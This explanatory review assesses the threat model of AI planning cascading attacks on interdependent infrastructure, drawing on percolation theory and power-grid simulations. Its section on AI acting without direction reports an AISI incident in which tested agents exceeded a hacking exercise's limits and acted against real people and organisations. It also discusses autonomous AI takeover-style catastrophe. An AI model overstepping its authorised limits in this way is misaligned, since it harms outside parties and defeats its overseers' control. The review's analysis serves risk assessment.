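# AI planning and cascading failures across interdependent infrastructure: the threat model and the evidence

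## What the threat model claims

Governments use the term critical infrastructure for the systems a society cannot easily do without, such as electricity, gas, water, transport and communications. These systems depend on one another. Water companies run their pumps on electricity, many power stations need water for cooling, and both rely on telecommunications to monitor equipment spread across large areas. A failure in one system can therefore spread to others, and since the 1990s engineers and security agencies have worried that an attacker might exploit these dependencies.

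A more recent worry is that artificial intelligence (AI) could plan a compound attack, meaning an attack on more than one system, or in more than one stage, whose effects the attacker intends to combine. A threat model describes who might attack, how, and with what result. In this one, an AI could design the attack so that most of the damage comes from failures spreading by themselves and from the defenders' reactions.

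### How infrastructures depend on one another

A dependency runs one way, as when a house relies on a power company that can do without it. Two infrastructures are interdependent when each needs the other to work. In *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, Lewis and Petit treat an interdependency as two dependencies in opposite directions, which analysts have to study one at a time.

The standard classification of infrastructure interdependencies comes from *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), which sorts them into four kinds: physical, cyber, geographic and logical. The paper was written after the failure of a single communications satellite in 1998 and a long power crisis in California. Penn State's teaching material reprints the paper's definitions and examples.

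Two infrastructures are physically interdependent when each needs something material that the other produces. For example, a railway brings coal to a power station, which supplies the railway with electricity. A cyber interdependency exists when the condition of an infrastructure depends on information sent over a network, as a grid's does when its operators run it through computerised control systems. Infrastructures are geographically interdependent when one local event can affect them all. A bridge fire, for example, can damage both a power line and a fibre-optic cable that run under the bridge, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Logical interdependency covers any link that is not physical, cyber or geographic. For example, cheap petrol in summer can draw more holidaymakers onto the highways and slow traffic.

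Geographic interdependency differs from the other kinds because nothing passes between the two systems. The power line's failure does not cause the cable under the bridge to fail. Logical interdependency is unusual because it works through human decisions. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complained that it had become a catch-all for "human factors", which analysts rarely build into their assessments. That omission matters to any claim about predicting how defenders will behave.

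### How failures combine

Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016), in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, distinguish cascading, escalating and common-cause failures. In a cascading failure, one failure causes another, as when a power cut stops the water pumps and the taps run dry. In an escalating failure, one disruption aggravates another that began independently. For example, if a water main bursts while the phones happen to be down, the repair crew hears of it hours late and the flood gets worse. In a common-cause failure, one outside cause produces several failures at once, as when a cold spell freezes the water pipes and ices up the power lines.

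Fraunhofer's *Cascading Effect* gives a definition from the European research project CIPRNet in which a cascade must cross from one infrastructure into another. Power engineers also use the word for a chain of failures inside a single grid. The threat model draws on both senses, so a cascade is best defined broadly here, as a failure that causes further failures in the same system or another.

After a disaster these patterns are easy to confuse, since each leaves several services down at once. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI might contribute to civilisational catastrophe, warn that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. A storm that wrecks ten systems separately is poor evidence that an attacker could bring them all down by attacking one.

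A real but modest cascade occurred in Rome in 2004. According to Stergiopoulos and colleagues, a pipe broke at a telecommunications site and the flood disabled the main power supply, backup generators and batteries. An airport closed its check-in and baggage services, banks and post offices slowed down, a press agency had trouble sending data, the electricity distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its network, and many landlines and mobile phones stopped working. All the affected services were direct customers of the flooded site.

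### How a grid protects itself

Electricity networks store little energy, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second; when supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Automatic controls and human operators continuously adjust the output of power stations to hold it steady. If a large plant goes offline and the reserves cannot cover the gap, they deliberately cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which is called load shedding.

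A protective relay disconnects a line, generator or other piece of equipment when it senses dangerous electrical conditions. This protects the equipment from damage, but the power that was flowing through a disconnected line immediately shifts to the remaining lines. Relays and load shedding are both countermeasures, meaning automatic or human steps to limit a failure or an attack. If they don't prevent a blackout, operators begin restoration, which includes starting power stations without outside power.

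Infrastructure companies use two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles data and office work, such as email and billing. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. An intruder who gets into a water company's IT may steal customer records while the water keeps flowing. To cause a physical failure directly, the intruder has to affect the OT.

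### The five premises

With these terms in place, the threat model comes down to five premises.

1. Failures cross from one infrastructure to another, and the total damage can far outgrow the event that started it.
2. An attacker can foresee this spread well enough to plan on it.
3. An attacker can also foresee the defenders' countermeasures, and can make them worsen the failure.
4. AI can plan and carry out such operations better than present attackers can.
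5. The harm would be catastrophic, and neither local nor brief.

The full claim needs all five, and evidence for one does little to support the next. A reader could accept the first because of any large blackout and still doubt the other four. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that AI catastrophe arguments in general need separate support for each step from a first failure to a final disaster.

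The first premise is the oldest and most widely supported, and it does not depend on AI. According to *System and Sector Interdependencies*, a chapter in a Wiley handbook on homeland security, a US government commission warned in the 1990s that a small disturbance could cascade into a regional or national problem. *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, in the same handbook, concludes that a modest attack on well-chosen components can become a widespread failure. The North American blackout of 2003 and the Texas outages of 2021 made the idea more credible. Lloyd's, the insurance market, based a hypothetical attack on it in 2015, as did RAND's *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks* in 2024.

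Recorded cascades between infrastructures seem to be broad more than deep. Stergiopoulos and colleagues cite failure statistics, compiled from media reports, in which these cascades are more common than people had expected but seldom affect systems four or five steps down a chain. Press reports probably miss faint effects far from the source, so the true depth may be somewhat greater. Even a shallow cascade can be large, and most recorded cascades began in energy or communications, which serve nearly everyone directly.

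Arithmetic gives one reason for the shallowness, and it bears on the second premise too. In the method that Stergiopoulos and colleagues use, the likelihood that a failure reaches the end of a chain of *n* dependencies is the product of the likelihoods of the links:

*L* = *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

The risk to the last system in a chain is the product of the likelihoods that each link passes the failure on, multiplied by the impact on that system. If each link passes the failure on seven times out of ten, a chain of five links does so about 17 times out of 100. Links are not always independent, since one stressed system can load several neighbours at once, and then the product can be too high or too low. The larger problem is that the likelihoods come from risk assessments by the owners of each infrastructure, and where nobody has an estimate, the method may set the likelihood to one, as if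 every failure were certain to spread. That is sensible for a defender preparing for the worst, but it makes the result nearly worthless as a forecast on which to base a plan.

Researchers have long said that they cannot predict cascades well. The 1990s commission thought that complexity could hide interdependencies until a major failure exposed them. *Cyber and Physical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Kelic, Warren and Phillips, Sandia National Laboratories, 2008) found that a large body of research on cyberattacks had produced no clear understanding of the cascading effects. A decade or so later, Lewis and Petit still called that understanding limited, and *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks*, which discusses the Texas storm, argues that no single operator, agency or government can understand or monitor the whole system. A sufficiently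 capable AI might overcome this problem if the obstacle is the difficulty of the reasoning, but its capability would help much less if the obstacle is missing data, scattered among thousands of companies that do not share it. The sources point mostly to missing data, though an attacker content with a fair chance of serious damage would need less data than one who wants a particular outcome.

The third premise requires predicting how people will respond, as well as machines. It is more plausible for automatic countermeasures, which follow fixed rules, than for those of human operators, who improvise, telephone one another and change their minds. Operators' decisions are a form of logical dependency, the kind Petit and Lewis found analysts neglecting, so little research exists to judge this premise either way.

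Opinion is divided on the fourth premise, which concerns what AI would add. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of US officials, researchers and people from five infrastructure sectors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants worried that AI would lower the barrier to entry for attackers, but the report notes that AI by itself does not necessarily create a new threat, because capable attackers already target these systems. The use it calls potentially more transformative, attackers turning to AI for insight into what to disrupt, is also the closest to the threat model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of frontier AI and infrastructure security published in August, still lists how AI affects the skill and resources an attack requires as a research question.

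Few sources put a number on the fifth premise. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on combining narrative and quantitative risk analysis, lists coordinated failure of power generation and grids among its examples of catastrophic AI risk, but says the statistical distribution of the losses, including the extreme cases, is unknown. The duration of an outage matters as much as its extent. Stergiopoulos and colleagues use a scale that runs from fifteen minutes to more than four weeks, and the same broken link can be a nuisance at one end and a disaster at the other. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even widespread infrastructure failure would not by itself be an existential catastrophe, because people may still be able to survive, adapt and rebuild. Their argument does not rule out a lesser catastrophe.

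### People using AI, and AI acting without direction

The threat model has two versions. In one, people who already want to do harm use AI to plan attacks or to hack. In the other, an AI system attacks without anyone directing it to.

The first version has more advocates. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a chain in which a developer releases a model with offensive cyber abilities, a malicious user carries out an attack with it, and the consequences include compromised infrastructure and international conflict. Safeguards can be added to the model, to the defences or at the stage of limiting damage. But the chain goes from attack to catastrophe in a single step, which contains all of the first three premises.

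*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google head Schmidt and Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, goes further. They argue that only states and highly skilled operatives can now mount sophisticated attacks on infrastructure, but that AI could give rogue groups this ability and coordinate attacks on many targets at once. They expect attackers to keep the advantage because operators often cannot interrupt a service to update its software. They also foresee states gaining an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a rival's infrastructure. Most of this argument concerns breaching systems quickly and at scale. It gives the fourth premise some support but barely addresses whether anyone could foresee the effects of a breach.

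The same authors discuss the second version under loss of control, where one person releases a capable AI without safeguards, or automated AI research advances faster than the precautions around it. Their sketch of how such an AI might cause a catastrophe does not involve the power grid. A framework in *All Governances Papers*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, advises treating critical national infrastructure as a high-stakes setting for AI and checking for cascading failures across connected AI and non-AI systems. This advice is a precaution, not a prediction that an AI would plan an attack.

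An AI acting without human direction would have to supply everything a human attacker otherwise would. Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions for an autonomous catastrophe include access to the relevant systems, persistence over time, strategic competence and weak safeguards. The AI would also need a goal that the attack served. The physical premises are the same in both versions of the threat model, so the autonomous version is harder to establish only because its fourth premise requires much more.

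Early in 2026, the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave a direct reason to doubt that AI could meet that demand. It judged that AI systems could help at many stages of a cyberattack but "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Agents lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so the judgement is now weak evidence about what they can do.

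One incident bears on whether an AI would act against outsiders without permission. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a routine cyber evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" by the agents under test. People had assigned the agents a hacking exercise, and the agents went beyond its limits. Deciding unprompted to attack a power system would be a much bigger step.

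## How percolation theory explains sudden collapse

Percolation theory describes how networks break up as they lose parts. It provides a mathematical basis for the threat model's first premise, that damage can far outgrow the event that started it. The theory treats a network as nodes, such as power stations or computers, and the links between them. Its main quantity is the percolation threshold, the fraction of nodes that must survive for a large connected part to remain.

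The working part of a single network usually shrinks gradually as the network approaches its threshold. In 2010 a group of physicists showed that when two networks depend on each other, a large part of both can keep working until a slightly bigger failure makes both collapse completely. Much of the research since then has examined when this happens and when the collapse is gradual.

### One random network

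The simplest model is the Erdős–Rényi network, in which links join pairs of nodes at random. A node's degree is its number of links, and *a* is the average degree. If *a* is greater than 1, a sizeable share of the nodes belongs to one connected cluster, the giant component, and the rest are in small fragments. Theorists usually count a node as working only if it is in the giant component, because they assume small fragments cannot function alone.

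Suppose a random failure leaves a fraction *p* of the nodes, and let *P* be the fraction of the original nodes that are in the giant component afterwards. Son, Bizhani and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading*, treat the giant component like an epidemic, which a node catches if at least one of its neighbours has it. An average node has *aP* links to the giant component, and because links fall at random, the chance of having none is e^(−*aP*). To be in the giant component, a node must survive the first failure and have at least one such link, so

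*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*aP*))

*P* = 0 always solves this equation. When *P* is very small, the right-hand side is close to *paP*, which is larger than *P* only if *pa* is greater than 1. A giant component therefore exists only when *p* is above 1/*a*. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, a 2010 review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, gives this threshold. With an average degree of 4, the threshold is 0.25. The giant component shrinks smoothly as *p* falls toward it, from 59% of the original nodes at *p* = 0.65 to 9% at 0.30 and 2% at 0.26.

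### Two networks that depend on each other

The two-network model comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, *Nature*, 2010). Each node in network A is paired at random with one node in network B, and the two depend on each other, so if either fails, the other does too. The links within each network are also random. The physicists had the 2003 Italian blackout in mind, though how well it fits the model is a separate question.

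The failure spreads in stages. In stage 1, some of A's nodes fail at random, along with their partners in B. The loss splits A into clusters, and every node outside the largest cluster fails too. In stage 2, the partners of those nodes fail in B. Because B's links join different pairs, B breaks in different places and loses some nodes whose partners in A were still working. Those partners fail in stage 3, A breaks up further, and the damage goes back and forth until a stage in which nothing more fails. Whatever is left is the mutual giant component, the large set of nodes that stays connected in both networks. This back and forth doesn't happen in a single network. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026), a review, describes ordinary percolation as static, since losing nodes changes what is connected all at once.

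Each stage has the same effect as one larger random failure in an undamaged network, so the single-network formula gives the size of every stage. The table shows two cascades between networks of average degree 4 that differ only in the size of the first failure.

| Stage | Nodes still working if 65% survive the first failure | Nodes still working if 60% survive |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 60% |
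| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 48% | 39% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% |
| 10 | 46% | 27% |
| 14 | 46% | 11% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

In the milder case, the cascade stops with about 46% of the nodes still working. In the other, which starts with only five fewer working nodes per hundred, no working nodes remain. Between the fifth and tenth stages of that cascade, the networks lose less than two percentage points per stage and could easily seem to be stabilizing. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* that a small intervention during this plateau might be enough to stop the cascade.

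### The condition for survival

The final outcome can be worked out without following the stages at all, as Son and colleagues showed. Since partners work or fail together, each pair can be treated as one node with two sets of links, A-links and B-links. It belongs to the mutual giant component if it survives the first failure, has at least one A-link to the component and has at least one B-link to it. The two sets of links are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

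*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*aP*))²

The factor *p* appears only once because the first failure removes both partners together.

To find the threshold, let *x* = *aP*, the average number of links of one kind that a node has to the mutual giant component. The equation becomes

*ap* = *x* / (1 − e^(−*x*))²

The right-hand side is very large when *x* is close to zero and grows again when *x* is large, so it has a lowest value in between. Setting its derivative to zero gives e^*x* = 1 + 2*x*, which holds at *x* ≈ 1.2564, where the right-hand side is about 2.4554. If *ap* is smaller than that, only *P* = 0 solves the equation. The conditions for survival are therefore

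*p* ≥ 2.4554/*a*, with *P* = 1.2564/*a* at the threshold itself.

For an average degree of 4, the threshold is about 0.614, compared with 0.25 for a single network. About 31% of the nodes are still working at that threshold, but a slightly larger initial failure makes them all fail.

The square in the equation makes the collapse abrupt. Suppose a connected cluster holds 1% of the nodes, the average degree is 4 and nothing has failed yet. In a single network, about 3.9% of nodes have a link to the cluster, so the giant component must be bigger than the cluster. In two networks, only about 0.15% have a link to it in both, so a mutual cluster of 1% cannot sustain itself. The mutual giant component is therefore either large or absent, whereas a single network's can shrink gradually to zero. Sharabi, Bashan and colleagues (2026), in *Percolation on interdependent one-dimensional long-range networks*,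 use the same reasoning for a newer model. The curve for one network has a positive slope at zero, and squaring it makes that slope zero.

The decline steepens a little before the jump. With an average degree of 4, the share of working nodes falls from 46% at *p* = 0.65 to 37% at 0.62, reaches 31%, and then drops to zero. Physicists call this a hybrid transition because it combines a jump with behaviour normally seen near a gradual transition, according to the review *Multilayer network science* (2025).

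The preprint by Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), which has the same title as the *Nature* paper, gives the critical average degree for two undamaged networks as 2.445 in its abstract. This is almost certainly a slip, because the preprint's text derives 2.4554, the published text has the same value, and Son and colleagues later obtained 2.455407 by a separate method. The published abstract leaves the number out.

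The formulas are exact only for infinitely large networks. In a finite network the threshold is a range, which narrows in proportion to 1/√*N* as the number of nodes *N* grows. In the preprint's simulations of 128,000-node networks with a first failure just past the threshold, some networks collapsed completely and others kept a mutual giant component, although all had the same average degree and lost the same share of nodes at random. This matters for the second premise, that an attacker can foresee the spread, because even in a model with known rules, averages do not determine what a particular network will do near its threshold.

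Valdez and colleagues say that such models demonstrate possible mechanisms and cannot replace the detailed engineering predictions that a particular system needs. The first failure in the basic model is also random, whereas an attacker would choose the target. Later theory covers failures that hit nodes of particular degrees first, but it still describes the average behavior of large random networks.

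### Why hubs stop helping

Real networks often have a few hubs, nodes with a great many links. In a single network, this broad spread of degrees protects against random failures, because they rarely hit a hub and the surviving hubs hold the rest together. The standard model is the scale-free network, in which the number of nodes with *k* links falls off as *k* to the power −λ. When λ is 3 or less, an infinitely large single network has a threshold of zero, so it keeps a giant component however many nodes fail at random.

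Buldyrev and colleagues proved that two such networks that depend on each other have a threshold above zero even when λ is between 2 and 3. They also simulated several kinds of network, each with 50,000 nodes and an average degree of 4, and found that a broader spread of degrees always gave a higher threshold, the opposite of the usual rule for single networks.

Interdependence makes networks with hubs more vulnerable for two reasons. First, partners are paired at random, so a hub's partner is usually a poorly connected node. A hub with a hundred links fails if its partner loses its only neighbour. Second, if the average degree stays fixed, a network with hubs must also have many nodes with few links, and these are the easiest to cut off. A single network can keep working without them, but in an interdependent pair each one that fails also takes down its partner.

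Interdependent networks are therefore most robust when every node has the same number of links (its degree). Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2011), in *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks*, found that such networks are much more robust than Erdős–Rényi networks with the same average degree.

How far this applies outside the model depends on whether nodes are paired at random. If well-connected nodes in one network relied mainly on well-connected nodes in the other, the first reason would largely disappear. Son and colleagues note that the transition is generally not abrupt when two networks are correlated.

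### When only some nodes depend on the other network

Few real systems are as tightly coupled as the basic model assumes. A telephone exchange with its own generator, for example, can keep working when the local grid fails. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore let only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on the other. When that fraction is high, the networks collapse abruptly. Below a critical value, they collapse gradually, although failures still cascade back and forth between them.

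If a fraction *q* of the nodes in each of two identical networks depends on the other, and there is no first failure, the equation from Son and colleagues is

*P* = (1 − e^(−*aP*))(1 − *q*e^(−*aP*))

When *P* is small, the second factor is close to 1 − *q*, rather than close to zero as in the basic model. The independent nodes need a link in only one network, so they can sustain a small cluster. With enough of them, the giant component can shrink gradually to nothing, as it does in a single network.

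The critical value depends on how well connected the networks are. Son and colleagues find a changeover at *q* = 1/3 for networks with an average degree of 1.5, which is only just enough to hold them together. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (Bashan, Berezin and colleagues, 2012) gives a value of one half for two networks of average degree 4 that both lose nodes in the first failure. The dependence can also be unequal. Parshani and colleagues consider the case where every node in B depends on A. In well-connected networks, the collapse is then gradual if fewer than about 21% of the nodes in A depend on B.

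These high values matter for the threat model because they mean an abrupt collapse requires a lot of mutual dependence, at least in random networks. A system with widespread backup supplies might not have enough. Checking this would require dependency data that companies seldom share.

Another strict assumption is that every small fragment stops working. *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components* (Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2016) relaxes it by letting any cluster of at least a minimum size keep working. In networks with random dependencies, the collapse was gradual when the minimum was two nodes but still abrupt when it was three or more.

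### More than two networks

Adding networks makes matters worse. For *n* networks that all have average degree *a*, and in which the dependencies form no loops, Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, derived

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*aP*))^*n*

Setting *n* to 1 gives the formula for a single network, and setting it to 2 gives the one for a pair. A node now needs a link to the mutual giant component in every network, so each additional network raises the threshold and enlarges the final jump. With an average degree of 4, the formula gives these values:

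| Number of networks | Fraction that must survive the first failure | Nodes still working just before the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | shrinks to 0% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 67% |

Six networks would need an average degree slightly above 4 to hold together even before anything failed. This threshold is the same whether the networks form a chain, a star or any other branching pattern without loops.

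Loops can be much more damaging. Suppose A depends on B, B on C, and C on A, with random pairing at each step. The failure of one node in A then leads to the failure of a different node in A, which starts another round. Gao and colleagues found that no mutual giant component survives such a loop, however dense the networks are. The same problem can arise with only two networks if the dependencies are not mutual, so that a node's partner relies on some third node. In *Percolation of a general network of networks*, Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2013) showed that two fully dependent networks of this kind collapse after the loss of a single node.

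The 2013 paper also considers partial dependence in which partners depend on each other. In this case, the outcome depends on how many networks each network directly depends on, regardless of the total number. Collapse is gradual when dependence is weak and abrupt when it is stronger. Above a further limit, the networks fall apart as soon as one node fails. This last case is hard to reconcile with the real world, where single components fail every day and national infrastructure keeps running. Real systems evidently have fewer or looser dependencies than this case assumes.

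### Networks laid out in space

Power lines and cables mostly join nearby places, but links in a random network don't depend on distance. To study the effect of distance, physicists use a lattice, a regular grid in which each node links only to its nearest neighbours. Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, simulated two square lattices in which each node depends on a randomly chosen node in the other lattice, at most *r* steps away in each direction.

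When *r* is zero, each node depends on the one in the same position in the other lattice. The two lattices then break in the same places, so neither causes further damage in the other, and the pair behaves like a single lattice with a threshold of 0.593. As *r* grows to about 8, the threshold rises to 0.738 and the collapse remains gradual. Beyond that, the collapse is abrupt, and the threshold slowly falls to 0.683 for dependencies of unlimited length. At that limit, about 60% of the nodes are still working just before everything fails.

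The pair is therefore most fragile when dependencies are of intermediate length. Chance then leaves some areas with fewer surviving nodes than others, and one of these may fail completely. Nodes around the edge of the resulting hole lose many of their partners at once, so the hole grows until it covers the whole system. *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026) similarly contrasts damage that grows locally when dependencies are short with damage that cascades across the entire system when they are long.

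In the same year, Bashan and colleagues came to a more alarming conclusion about lattices in which only a fraction *q* of the nodes have dependencies, which can be of any length. Random networks collapse gradually when *q* is below a critical value, but they found that lattices collapse abruptly at any value above zero. This happens because a single lattice's giant component shrinks more and more steeply as the lattice nears its threshold, where the slope becomes infinite. Each loss of nodes in one lattice then causes a disproportionately large loss in the other, so even a weak connection is enough to start a runaway cascade.

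From this they predicted that real infrastructure laid out in space would collapse abruptly at any level of interdependence. That seems too strong, because the result assumes that a node's partner may be anywhere in the system. Li and colleagues, a team that included three of the same physicists, found that short dependencies make the collapse gradual even when every node has one. Many physical dependencies probably are short, since a pumping station usually takes its power from a nearby substation. Dependencies on distant control centres are longer, and it isn't obvious how many lattice steps either kind would correspond to.

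Son and colleagues suggested in 2011 that spatial networks do not in general collapse abruptly, which seemed to contradict later results. The range of the dependencies, *r*, mostly explains the disagreement. *Percolation transitions in the survival of interdependent agents on multiplex networks* (2015) re-examined the lattice model with new simulations and also found that the transition looks abrupt once *r* exceeds about 8.

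As more networks are linked, collapse becomes abrupt at shorter dependency lengths. *Robustness of a Network Formed of Spatially Embedded Networks* (2014) found that with 11 lattices, collapse becomes abrupt at a dependency length of one step.

Spatial models also produce something close to the event in the threat model. Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023), in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks*, review simulations in which all the nodes within a small circle fail. Under some conditions, a hole smaller than a critical radius doesn't spread, while a larger one spreads until the whole system has failed. The critical radius does not grow with the size of the system, so in a very large network the failure of a tiny fraction of the nodes can bring down the rest, wherever the hole is. This is good evidence that small causes can have enormous effects in principle. However, the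 critical radius depends on the range of the dependencies and on how intact the networks already are, and at some values of both no small hole spreads. Someone relying on the effect would have to know which conditions applied.

Getting the conditions slightly wrong can change the kind of collapse as well as its timing. In October 2026, Sharabi and colleagues studied pairs of one-dimensional networks in which distant nodes can be linked. A parameter σ controls how quickly links become rarer with distance, so a low σ means many long links. Each node depends on the node in the same position in the other network. In their simulations, the collapse was abrupt when σ was 0.35 or less and gradual when it was 0.4 or more. A simpler approximate theory predicted the collapse threshold to within 0.6% for every σ up to 0.5, but it predicted an abrupt collapse on both sides of this divide. A model can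 therefore predict very accurately how much damage a system can take and still be wrong about whether it will fail suddenly.

Physicists have built a laboratory counterpart to interdependent infrastructure, since nobody can run such experiments on a country's real systems. Gross and colleagues describe an experiment that stacked two thin networks of disordered superconductors, materials that lose their electrical resistance when cold, with a layer between them that conducts heat but not electricity. Heat from one network could push the other out of its superconducting state, much as a failed node disables its partner. Each network changed state gradually on its own as the temperature rose, but when coupled, both switched abruptly at the same temperature, after a plateau like the one in the two-network model. The experiment confirms that feedback between two real systems can produce a sudden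 collapse. However, it covered only long-range coupling, and in 2023 the intermediate range, where the lattice models predict that a small hole can spread, was still untested.

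## Where real power grids depart from the theory

Percolation models assume that nodes work as long as they stay connected, but a connected power grid can still fail. Each line can carry only a limited amount of power, and when one fails, its load shifts to other lines and can overload them. Engineers therefore simulate cascades by recalculating the flow on every line after each failure. These physics-based models are a better test of the threat model's second premise, that an attacker can foresee a cascade well enough to plan on it, because they include the overloads that drive many large blackouts.

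### Why the next failure can be far away

For the most part, grid operators cannot choose the route that power takes. It spreads over every path between the generators and the customers, and more of it takes the paths with less reactance, a line's opposition to alternating current. Engineers often calculate the result with a simplified method, the DC power-flow model. The flow on a line between two nodes *i* and *j* is

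*F* = (θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*) / *x*

Here *x* is the line's reactance, and θ is the phase angle at each node, which measures how far the alternating voltage there is ahead of the voltage elsewhere. At every node, the power generated minus the power used must equal the total flowing out through the lines. Together, these conditions determine the flow on every line, so a change in one place can alter flows throughout the grid.

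Suppose two routes together carry 100 megawatts between the same two places, and one has three times the reactance of the other. The difference in phase angle between the two ends is the same for both routes, so the lower-reactance route carries 75 megawatts and the other carries 25. If the lower-reactance route fails, the other has to carry all 100 megawatts, four times its previous load, even if it runs through a different region.

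Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, give the example of a small network that loses one node. Many topological models, which use only the pattern of connections, pass the failed node's load to its two neighbours. Under the laws of electricity, the power instead flows through other nodes, and one of the two neighbours carries none.

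In a real grid, the next component to fail may be hundreds of miles from the last one, according to Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. They cite a 1996 blackout in the western United States in which many consecutive failures were that far apart. A map of the grid is therefore a poor guide to where a cascade will go. A forecast also needs the reactance and capacity of each line and the current generation and demand at each node.

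### How well network maps predict blackouts

Hines and colleagues measured how much the missing physics matters. They simulated failures in 40 areas of the grid that serves the eastern United States and in a standard 300-node test network. In each one they removed up to ten nodes, chosen either at random or deliberately, and recorded two topological measures and the size of the blackout. The topological measures were the average distance between nodes and the connectivity loss, which is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. The blackout size came from a simulation that recalculated the power flows, disconnected overloaded lines and cut off customers when supply fell short.

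The three measures followed similar trends when averaged over many simulations, but often gave different results in individual cases. The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477 over all the simulations, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. For random failures, the correlation was only 0.21. Connectivity loss gave a rough idea of the smallest blackout to expect, but the actual blackout could be almost any size above that. Many disturbances that cut off less than 10% of the connections to generators caused very large blackouts. Which kind of attack appeared most damaging also depended on the measure used.

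Two reasonable methods, applied to the same grid and the same initial failure, often give very different forecasts. The benchmark was another simulation, which Hines and colleagues acknowledge simplifies the behaviour of generators, relays and operators, so the comparison cannot show how well a physics-based model predicts real blackouts.

### What a communication network adds

In the percolation models, a grid and its communication network can only harm each other, but grid companies connect the two so that operators can see and control distant equipment. Whether the connection makes cascades worse depends on what happens to a power station or substation that loses contact with its control centre.

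Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, assume that a power node fails when it loses its communication link. They argue that this is reasonable for a grid already under stress, where nobody can correct an imbalance before the protective relays act. They simulated a power grid and a communication network, each with 500 nodes and an average degree of 4. When they ignored power flow, most of the remaining nodes stayed connected after small failures, and the large component shrank sharply only when about half the nodes were gone. When they included power flow, no large component survived a failure of any size. On this evidence, theory that ignores power flow underestimates the danger.

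The researchers then tried to stop the cascade. Simple load shedding, which cut demand and generation until no line was overloaded, helped after small failures but was not enough once more than 10% of the nodes had failed. Some of the customers it cut off were communication nodes, and the generators that relied on those nodes then failed too. The researchers therefore designed a two-phase control method. It first identifies the nodes that are bound to fail because they have lost every connection they need. It then reduces generation and demand so that no line is overloaded and every remaining communication node keeps its power supply. This stops the cascade in a single stage, and in many scenarios the grid still served nearly as much demand as possible. The method assumes a control centre that knows the state of the whole network and can act before the relays do. The same initial failure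 can lead to a near-total collapse or a limited outage depending on the control method, so an outsider would have to know which method is in use to predict the result.

Korkali and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion using a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and a communication network with nearly the same layout. They varied the coupling, the share of grid nodes linked to a communication node, from none to all. At each level, they ran 1,000 trials in which 5% of the nodes failed at random, and counted how often at least half of the system still worked. They compared a percolation model of the kind described earlier with three models that include power flows and a control centre.

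| Model | How failures pass between the networks | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Percolation | Automatically in both directions; communications have no useful function | Less robust |
| Vulnerable | A grid node shuts down at once if its communication node fails | Less robust |
| Intermediate | A local power cut may disable the communication node; the grid node then runs without central control | More robust |
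| Ideal | Communication nodes never fail | More robust |

In the two models where coupling helped, the control centre received measurements from the linked nodes and reduced generation and demand to relieve overloaded lines. Korkali and colleagues consider the intermediate model plausible and the vulnerable one unrealistic, because control equipment at substations almost always has backup batteries. In their 2014 preprint on the same experiments, they found that coupling did only slight harm in the vulnerable model, measured by the average share of demand still served.

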